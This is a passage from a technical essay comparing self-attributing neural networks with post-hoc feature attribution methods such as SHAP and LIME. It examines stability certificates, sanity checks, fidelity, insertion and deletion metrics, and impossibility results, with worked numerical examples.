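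The prediction can't change as long as the drops from the free features add up to less than 0.5. If we free income first, we can't free anything else, so the explanation contains the other two features. If we free those two instead, their drops add up to 0.4, so income alone is sufficient. Both explanations are minimal in the weaker sense, but the second is smaller.

For a neural additive model (NAM), we can always find the smallest sufficient subset of features by letting features vary one by one, starting with those that can lower the output the least. This only requires finding the lowest value of each one-feature network, so the hardness results for general networks don't apply.

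### Stability certificates

Even if a subset of the features leads to the right prediction, adding more of the original input can change that prediction. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, show a goldfish image that a vision transformer classifies correctly from the 25% of patches with the highest SHAP scores. When they add one more patch, the prediction changes to "axolotl".

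They call an explanation stable if no such addition changes the prediction. Stability differs from robust sufficiency because the added features have their real values. In the loan example, savings are a stable explanation for rejecting applicant B, because adding B's real income of zero never leads to approval.

Checking every possible addition is infeasible for most inputs, so Xue and colleagues certify stability only up to a radius $r$. Incremental stability means that adding up to $r$ features to the explanation leaves the prediction unchanged. Decremental stability means that the prediction also stays the same when up to $r$ features outside the explanation are removed from the full input.

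Their certificates apply to a smoothed version of the network. They make many masked copies of the input, in which each feature has a probability $\lambda$ of being kept, and average the network's class probabilities over the copies:

$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[h(x \odot s)\bigr], \qquad P(s_i = 1) = \lambda.$$

If we add one feature to the explanation, it appears in only a share $\lambda$ of the copies, and the others stay exactly the same. A probability can't change by more than 1 in any copy, so its average can't change by more than $\lambda$. Adding $r$ features can lower the probability of the leading class by at most $r\lambda$ and raise that of the runner-up by at most $r\lambda$. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their smoothed probabilities for the explanation, the certified radius is

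$$r = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2\lambda}.$$

Suppose $\lambda = 1/8$ and the smoothed network gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.80 and "axolotl" 0.15. The radius is $0.65/0.25 = 2.6$, so adding any two patches can't change the prediction. With the same probabilities and $\lambda = 1/2$, the radius would be 0.65, which doesn't cover even one patch.

Since the gap between two probabilities is at most 1, the radius cannot exceed $1/(2\lambda)$. Xue and colleagues divide each picture into 64 patches, so the maximum radius at $\lambda = 1/8$ is four patches, or only 6% of the picture. With 16 patches in the explanation, certifying every possible addition would require both radii to reach 24. $\lambda$ would then have to be at most 1/48, which would leave little more than one patch in each copy.

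An exact average over independent masks would take $2^n$ runs of the network. But the proof requires only that each feature has the right probability of being kept, not that features are kept independently. Xue and colleagues therefore generate all the masks from one random number, so that only $q$ different masks are possible. For example, with four features, $q = 4$ and $\lambda = 1/4$, each mask can keep exactly one feature. They normally use $q = 64$, so a smoothed prediction takes 64 runs.

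If the masks are the same for every input, the smoothed network is a SANN whose output is a probability. Each mask defines a group, the network's probability on that group is the atom, and every coefficient is $1/q$. The certificate holds because each feature belongs to a small share of the groups and the coefficients are fixed. Sum-of-Parts has no such bound, because one group can receive all the weight and the groups can change with the input.

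Smoothing also reduces accuracy, since the network has to classify heavily masked inputs. The loss was largest for ResNet-50 and smaller for the two transformers, even though Xue and colleagues had fine-tuned all three on masked inputs. The certificates are also conservative. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that changed the prediction, it often stayed the same until about half of the picture had been added.

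### Estimating stability from samples

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, replace the strict guarantee with a stability rate, the share of all additions of up to $r$ features that leave the prediction unchanged. They estimate this rate by trying $N$ random additions. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ if

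$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this requires 150 samples. If 141 of them leave the prediction unchanged, the estimate is 94%, and we can be 90% confident that the true rate is at least 84%. The number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the network or the input. The method also works on the original network, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but each certificate takes about 150 runs.

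Jin and colleagues also use sampling to certify the strict form of stability. If 22 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, we can be 90% confident that at most 10% of additions would change it. Calling this a certificate of strict stability is misleading, because a few additions may still change the prediction. Suppose a picture has 196 patches, the explanation contains 49, and one of the other 147 would change the prediction if added. With a radius of 1, all 22 samples would miss that patch 86% of the time. Testing all 147 patches would settle the question and take fewer runs than the 150 samples Jin and colleagues use in practice.

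For larger radii, the rate mostly reflects the largest additions, because they far outnumber the smaller ones. With 147 patches left and a radius of 10, about 93% of the possible additions contain exactly 10 patches. The rate can therefore be high even if adding only one or two patches often causes a failure.

In the experiments on images, explanations from LIME and SHAP were more stable than those from gradient methods, and all were more stable than random selections. The differences were less clear for text. The sampled guarantees remained informative at radii far beyond the limit of $1/(2\lambda)$.

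Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, often made predictions more stable with little loss of accuracy. To explain this, they write the output on masked inputs as a sum of terms, one for each group of features that is completely present. This is the same decomposition that removes insertion error for any function. Smoothing multiplies the term for a group of $k$ features by $\lambda^k$. Smoothing with $\lambda = 0.5$ therefore halves the effect of a single feature but divides the effect of a three-feature interaction by eight.

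Their bound on the stability rate is wrong because it leaves out groups that combine selected and added features. If the output is $x_1x_2$ and the explanation contains only $x_1$, adding $x_2$ changes the output from 0 to 1, but the bound implies that nothing can change. Including terms for the missing groups corrects the bound, and smoothing shrinks those terms too. The bound also assumes that smoothing doesn't affect how far the output can move before the prediction changes. Smoothing often reduces this margin, so the theory doesn't establish that a smoothed network is more stable.

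## How self-attribution differs from post-hoc attribution

Post-hoc scores describe an existing model. A self-attributing network replaces that model, so its contributions describe the replacement. For example, Sum-of-Parts (SOP) explains its own predictions, not those of its backbone.

SOP and its backbone often make different predictions. When You et al. tested both on ImageNet-S, SOP's error rate was 17 percentage points higher than the backbone's, so the backbone was right and SOP was wrong on at least 17% of the images. For those images, SOP's groups explain a prediction that the backbone did not make.

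The approaches are otherwise similar. LIME fits a linear model near an input, and that model attributes its own output perfectly. But the prediction still comes from the complex model, so the explanation is only as good as the linear model's fit to it. A SANN computes its prediction from the same sum that people read as the explanation.

The choice between a SANN and a post-hoc method depends on whether people need to explain an existing model or can choose a new one. A bank that has to explain why its model rejected an applicant last month needs an account of that model, which a SANN trained today can't provide. If the bank is choosing a model for next year, it can consider a SANN.

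The gap between explanation and decision also makes post-hoc methods easier to manipulate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of post-hoc methods, describes an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP. Both methods rely on altered inputs, which often look unlike real data. A developer could therefore build a lending model that uses race for real applicants and harmless features for anything that looks altered, and the scores would show only the harmless features. A Neural Additive Model (NAM) can't hide race this way, because it applies the same function of race to every input. SANNs whose coefficients depend on the whole input offer less protection, since a developer can move credit between groups without changing the output.

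### Sanity checks

According to You and colleagues, post-hoc attributions "fail to pass the sanity checks for faithfulness". But some methods passed in one of the two papers they cite for this, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018).

Adebayo and colleagues were worried that people judge heatmaps by their looks. An edge detector outlines the objects in a picture and can pass for an explanation, although it uses no model at all. They proposed two tests:

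- **Model randomization:** replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compare the heatmaps before and after.
- **Data randomization:** shuffle the training labels, train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its heatmaps with those of a properly trained network.

If a method's heatmaps barely change when the network's weights are randomized, they can't be showing what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their heatmaps stayed almost the same even after every weight was randomized.

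Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. Suppose three pixels have values of 0, 0.1 and 0.9. Their gradients are 2, 1 and −1 with trained weights, and −1, −2 and 1 with random weights. Multiplying the gradients by the pixel values gives 0, 0.1 and −0.9 with trained weights, and 0, −0.2 and 0.9 with random weights. The signs of the nonzero scores flip, but their order by size stays the same because the pixel values largely determine it. In the experiments, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, while the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost at once.

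Adebayo and colleagues didn't test LIME or SHAP. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT and a version of SHAP based on it do respond to random weights. Sarpong and Commey list no results for LIME or standard SHAP. The evidence therefore counts against guided backpropagation and its relatives, not against post-hoc methods in general.

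Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute even that narrower conclusion, arguing that the choice of task affects the result. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct heatmap highlights the digit, but a random network's heatmap may highlight it too. They designed tasks in which the two heatmaps should differ. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for a random one.

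Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists mostly of example heatmaps, and it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to the model, not that it does so reliably. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis in which Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input. But Yona and Greenfeld rightly say that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since passing it requires only that the heatmap depend on the model somehow. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges important shortcomings in checks that start from the top layer, and uses one such check only as a complementary diagnostic.

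SANNs don't automatically pass these checks either. The contributions in XDNN, the ReLU network without biases, are exactly gradient times input, one of the methods with mixed results. In SOP, the group generator has its own copy of the backbone. If we randomized only the backbone that makes the predictions, the contributions would change but the 20 candidate groups would not, and a user who looked only at the groups' outlines might not notice. So it is reasonable to run these checks on built-in explanations too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) did so for HiT, a transformer designed to show the influence of each patch, and found little similarity between its heatmaps before and after randomization.

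### Fidelity scores

You and colleagues also compare methods on fidelity, which measures how closely the scores add up to the output. They sum each class's scores, turn the sums into probabilities $\tilde p$ and compare these with the model's real probabilities $\hat p$:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\sum_k \hat p_k(x) \log \frac{\hat p_k(x)}{\tilde p_k(x)}\Bigr].$$

Lower is better, despite the name, and 0 means the two sets of probabilities are identical. The table shows the ImageNet results next to Sarpong and Commey's classification of which methods' scores should add up, in some cases apart from a constant.

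| Method | Should the scores add up? | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| SANNs | Yes | 0 |
| SHAP | Yes | 0.015 |
| RISE | No | 0.884 |
| LIME | Under some conditions | 3.866 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 7.161 |
| Grad-CAM | No | 10.406 |
| FullGrad | Yes | 13.567 |

A SANN scores 0 by definition, because its output is the sum of its contributions. Even an untrained SANN or one with the trivial decomposition would score 0.

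The test makes little sense for Grad-CAM, because its values only rank regions and have no fixed unit. Suppose a model's logits for two classes are 2 and 0. If the heatmap values for those classes add up to 20 and 0, the score is about 2.0. Dividing every value by 10 changes the score to 0, although the heatmaps look the same.

We can also make any method's scores add up to the logit without improving the explanation. If the LIME scores for a picture with 196 patches add up to 3.0 less than the logit, adding 0.0153 to each score closes the gap, but the ranking of the patches doesn't change and the user learns nothing new.

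In the table, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and FullGrad all did worse than no explanation would. If every patch had a score of zero for every class, $\tilde p$ would give each of the 1,000 classes the same probability, and the result could be at most $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, which is lower than the result for any of the three methods.

The results for integrated gradients and FullGrad probably reflect how You and colleagues computed the scores. Integrated gradients leave the output at the baseline out of their total, and the fidelity formula has no term for it. You and colleagues also list integrated gradients as needing a single forward pass, which is too few to approximate an integral. Sarpong and Commey warn that software can differ from a method's published formula, and such a difference may explain the figure for FullGrad.

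SHAP's nearly perfect result did not carry over to text. On MultiRC, SHAP scored 1.628, slightly worse than LIME's 1.550. The test shows only that the post-hoc methods' scores, as computed here, don't add up to the model's output, though You et al. conclude that these methods are not faithful to the model's predictions.

### Insertion and deletion scores

Insertion and deletion are standard tests of whether a method ranks features well. Insertion starts with a blank image, adds features from the highest attribution to the lowest, and averages the probability of the predicted class along the way. A good ranking makes the probability rise early, so a higher average is better. Deletion removes features from the complete image in the same order, and a lower average is better.

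The features in a group have no obvious order, so You et al. changed the procedure to grow or shrink all groups together, in steps of 10% of the features. For SOP and FRESH, attention scores determine which features come first. You et al. also divide each probability by the probability for the complete input, which allows scores above 1.

| Method | ImageNet: insertion | ImageNet: deletion | MultiRC: insertion | MultiRC: deletion |
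|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOP | 0.930 | 0.109 | 1.018 | 0.949 |
| SHAP-F | 0.878 | 0.421 | 0.840 | 0.839 |
| LIME-F | 0.859 | 0.476 | 0.869 | 0.778 |
| FRESH | 0.759 | 0.417 | 0.937 | 0.710 |
| BagNet | 0.626 | 0.595 | – | – |
| XDNN | 0.251 | 0.210 | – | – |

SOP had the best scores on ImageNet and the best insertion score on MultiRC, but its deletion score on MultiRC was the worst of all twelve methods.

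You et al. respond that the deletion score favours models that use few features. Suppose a picture shows three flowers. One model uses only the flower in the corner, with a contribution of 3, and another uses all three, with a contribution of 1 each. Deleting each model's top-ranked flower lowers the first model's logit by 3 and the second's by 1. The first model gets a better deletion score, although both explanations predicted the effect exactly.

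This argument is correct, but it also undermines the insertion scores. A model that recognises a flower from any small part of it will do well on insertion regardless of its explanation. The original tests avoid this problem by comparing different rankings for the same model. Here the models also differ, so a score depends on both the quality of the explanation and the behaviour of the model. The argument also doesn't explain why SOP, which has many groups, had the best deletion score on ImageNet.

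Another problem is that these tests mainly evaluate the attention scores of SOP's group generator, because SOP's explanation gives each group a contribution but doesn't rank the features inside it. You and colleagues also say that they set the deletion value to 1 whenever the prediction is wrong. SOP misclassified 26.7% of complete pictures, so it is hard to see how its average deletion value could be as low as 0.109 under that rule.

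The results also depend on what replaces the missing features. When You and colleagues used a random colour from the image instead of zeros, BagNet's insertion score rose from 0.626 to 0.878, which moved it from 13th of 15 methods to third. SOP stayed first, but its lead over SHAP-F shrank to 0.001.

### Comparing predicted and actual effects

Infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey credit to Yeh and colleagues, is a fairer test for both approaches. It directly measures how well the scores predict the effect of changing the input, by averaging the squared difference between the predicted and actual effects.

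The function $x_1x_2$ equals 1 when both features equal 1, and it falls to 0 if we remove the first feature, the second or both. The table shows the drops that three sets of scores predict.

| Removed | Actual drop | Scores (1/2, 1/2) | Scores (1, 0) | Scores (2/3, 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Both | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| **Infidelity** | | **0.17** | **0.33** | **0.11** |

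SHAP and integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, both give scores of 1/2 and 1/2. A SANN that uses $x_1$ as its atom and $x_2$ as the coefficient has contributions of 1 and 0. These contributions are part of the computation and add up exactly to the output, but they predict the effects of removing features less well than the post-hoc scores. The most accurate single-feature scores, 2/3 and 2/3, don't add up to the output. A SANN with one group for both features would have an infidelity of 0, because it predicts a drop of 1 in all three cases.

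### The choices behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey argue that no post-hoc attribution is free of assumptions. They describe the methods through five choices:

- The value function defines the model's output when some features are absent.
- The reference is the input that serves as the point of comparison.
- The path is the route from the reference to the input, along which a method such as integrated gradients averages.
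- The perturbation distribution determines which altered copies a method such as LIME tries.
- The conservation rule determines how a method such as DeepLIFT passes credit back through the layers.

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives 1/2 to each feature if the reference is (0, 0). If the reference is (1, 0), it gives 1 to $x_2$ and 0 to $x_1$, because only $x_2$ changes along the path. Sarpong and Commey conclude that we can learn about the model from a disagreement only when the methods share choices such as the reference.

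Their survey leaves out models with built-in explanations, but we can apply the same list to SANNs. A SANN computes its contributions while making the prediction, so it needs no path, perturbation distribution or conservation rule. The other two choices, what absence means and which reference to use, remain in a different form. SOP represents absence by setting hidden patches to zero, and a NAM measures each contribution relative to the average over the training data. Developers of a SANN also decide which groups it can use.

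In a self-attributing network, some of these decisions affect the predictions. For example, hiding patches poorly makes SOP less accurate, which its developers can measure. With a post-hoc method, a poor reference leaves the predictions unchanged, so the mistake is easier to miss. Self-attribution doesn't have this advantage for every choice, because re-centring a NAM's terms also leaves its predictions unchanged.

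### Impossibility results

Sarpong and Commey summarise a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) that no attribution method can satisfy summation, linearity and a form of faithfulness at once. Linearity means that when two models are added together, the scores for the combined model are the sum of the scores for each.

A single feature is enough to show part of the difficulty. These three functions all rise from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$:

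$$x, \qquad 2x - x^2, \qquad 3x - 2x^2.$$

With a reference of zero, the summation property requires a score of 1 for all three functions. But at $x = 1$ their slopes are 1, 0 and −1, so a small increase in $x$ would raise the first output, leave the second nearly unchanged and lower the third. A user can't tell from the score which of these will happen.

This problem comes from summation, so SANNs have it too. If a NAM used any of these functions as a term, the term's contribution at $x = 1$ would be 1. But a NAM's user can look at the whole curve and see the slope. SOP and FRESH have no such curves, so a user who wants to know the effect of a small change has to run the model again, as with SHAP.

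In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a different limit: no ranking of strongly correlated features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A stable ranking doesn't change when the model is retrained. A complete ranking has no ties, so "complete" here doesn't refer to summation.

The proof uses two features that carry the same information. Some good models rely more on the first, and other equally good models rely more on the second. A faithful ranking must put the features in opposite orders for these two groups of models, but a stable ranking must use the same order for all of them. A complete ranking can't tie the features either, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

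In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68%. How much a model favours one of two correlated features over the other depends on the type of model. For boosted trees, an idealised formula gives a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ between their importance scores, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At $\rho = 0.8$, one feature would seem 2.8 times as important as the other. For Lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty, the ratio is infinite.

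Lasso's contributions are exact because it is a linear model, so the result also applies to self-attributing models. NAMs trained on duplicate features behave the same way when a penalty discourages using both. SOP probably has a similar problem, because different training runs could produce different groups that support the same label equally well.

Two models that rely on different features should have different explanations, so the instability isn't a flaw in the explanations, and Caraker and colleagues say that they are not criticising SHAP. The danger is in treating one model's ranking as a fact about the world. They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting ties. This works well for NAMs, because the average of several NAMs is itself a NAM, and its averaged curves describe the averaged predictions exactly.

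### Where the two approaches agree

For a NAM, SHAP and the built-in explanation can give the same answer. Suppose we write the model as $f(x) = \beta + \sum_k f_k(x_k)$ and replace missing features with random values from the training data. If we know only the features in a set $S$, the expected output is

$$v(S) = \beta + \sum_{k \in S} f_k(x_k) + \sum_{k \notin S} \mathbb{E}[f_k(X_k)].$$

Adding feature $i$ to $S$ changes only its own term, so for every $S$ we have

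$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)].$$

The Shapley value averages this difference over all orders of adding the features. The difference is the same in every order, so the Shapley value equals the feature's contribution after centring.

In the lender's NAM from earlier, the intercept is 0.8, income contributes 0.6 and missed payments contribute −1.1. Adding missed payments lowers the expected logit by 1.1 whether they are added before income (from 0.8 to −0.3) or after it (from 1.4 to 0.3).

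Whether SHAP scores agree with the NAM's contributions depends on how SHAP fills in missing features. Some versions use values that are likely given the known features. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, both average zero, and the model is $f(x) = x_1$. Knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so these versions give each feature half the credit, although the model doesn't use $x_2$. Unlike the NAM's contributions, which describe what the model computes, these scores describe the information in the data.

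Self-attribution and post-hoc attribution also differ when a model contains interactions between features. At (1, 1) with a reference of zero, the functions $x_1x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$ both give each feature a Shapley value of 1/2. A SANN with suitable groups can represent them differently, with a single contribution of 1 from the pair for the product and a contribution of 1/2 from each feature for the average. Some post-hoc methods, such as the Shapley-Taylor index that Sarpong and Commey describe, also score combinations of features.

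Three post-hoc methods also reproduce the built-in explanation of XDNN, a ReLU network without biases whose attributions are gradient times input. In such a network, the gradient stays the same along the straight line from zero to the input, so integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives exactly gradient times input. Adebayo and colleagues note that DeepLIFT and a related method called LRP also reduce to gradient times input in these networks.

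AutoGnothi, a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues, is harder to classify. It adds to a fixed model a trained explainer that estimates Shapley values without the many model runs that SHAP needs. The explanation comes with the model, as in a SANN, but the scores don't produce the prediction, so AutoGnothi is still post-hoc by the definition used here.

You et al. converted AutoGnothi into a self-attributing model, as they did with SHAP. On ImageNet-S, the converted AutoGnothi had an error rate of 71%, compared with 31% for the converted SHAP. They explain the poor result by AutoGnothi's use of approximate Shapley values, but their version of SHAP was approximate too. The 71% error rate applies to the converted model, whereas AutoGnothi used as intended keeps the original predictions.

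### The case for post-hoc methods

The main advantage of post-hoc methods is that they leave the model unchanged, so it needs no retraining and loses no accuracy. On photographs, switching to SOP almost triples the number of errors. The advantage is smaller on tabular data, where additive models with pair terms can match the best unrestricted models.

Post-hoc attribution is sometimes the only option. LIME and the standard version of SHAP need only a model's outputs, so they can explain a model that a company offers as an online service. SOP needs the backbone's internal vectors, and NAMs and BagNet have to be trained from scratch.

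For some models, the scores can also be computed quickly. TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values for boosted trees, and Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves and $D$ the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that is about 400,000 steps. Trying every subset of 20 features would require more than a million evaluations of the model. "Exact" means only that the Shapley values are computed correctly, and they may not predict the effect of removing a feature.

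Post-hoc methods also let people ask new questions about the same model. A rejected applicant may want to know how they differ from the average applicant, or from someone the bank approved. People can use SHAP to answer both questions by changing the reference. Subtracting the other person's contributions also works for a NAM, but not for SOP, because its groups and weights may differ between the two applicants.

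Finally, a user can check post-hoc scores against the original model. If SHAP gives a patch a score of 2, the user can mask that patch, run the model again and see how far the logit falls. The same test is useful for a SANN whose coefficients depend on the whole input, since its contributions don't guarantee how far the logit will fall either.
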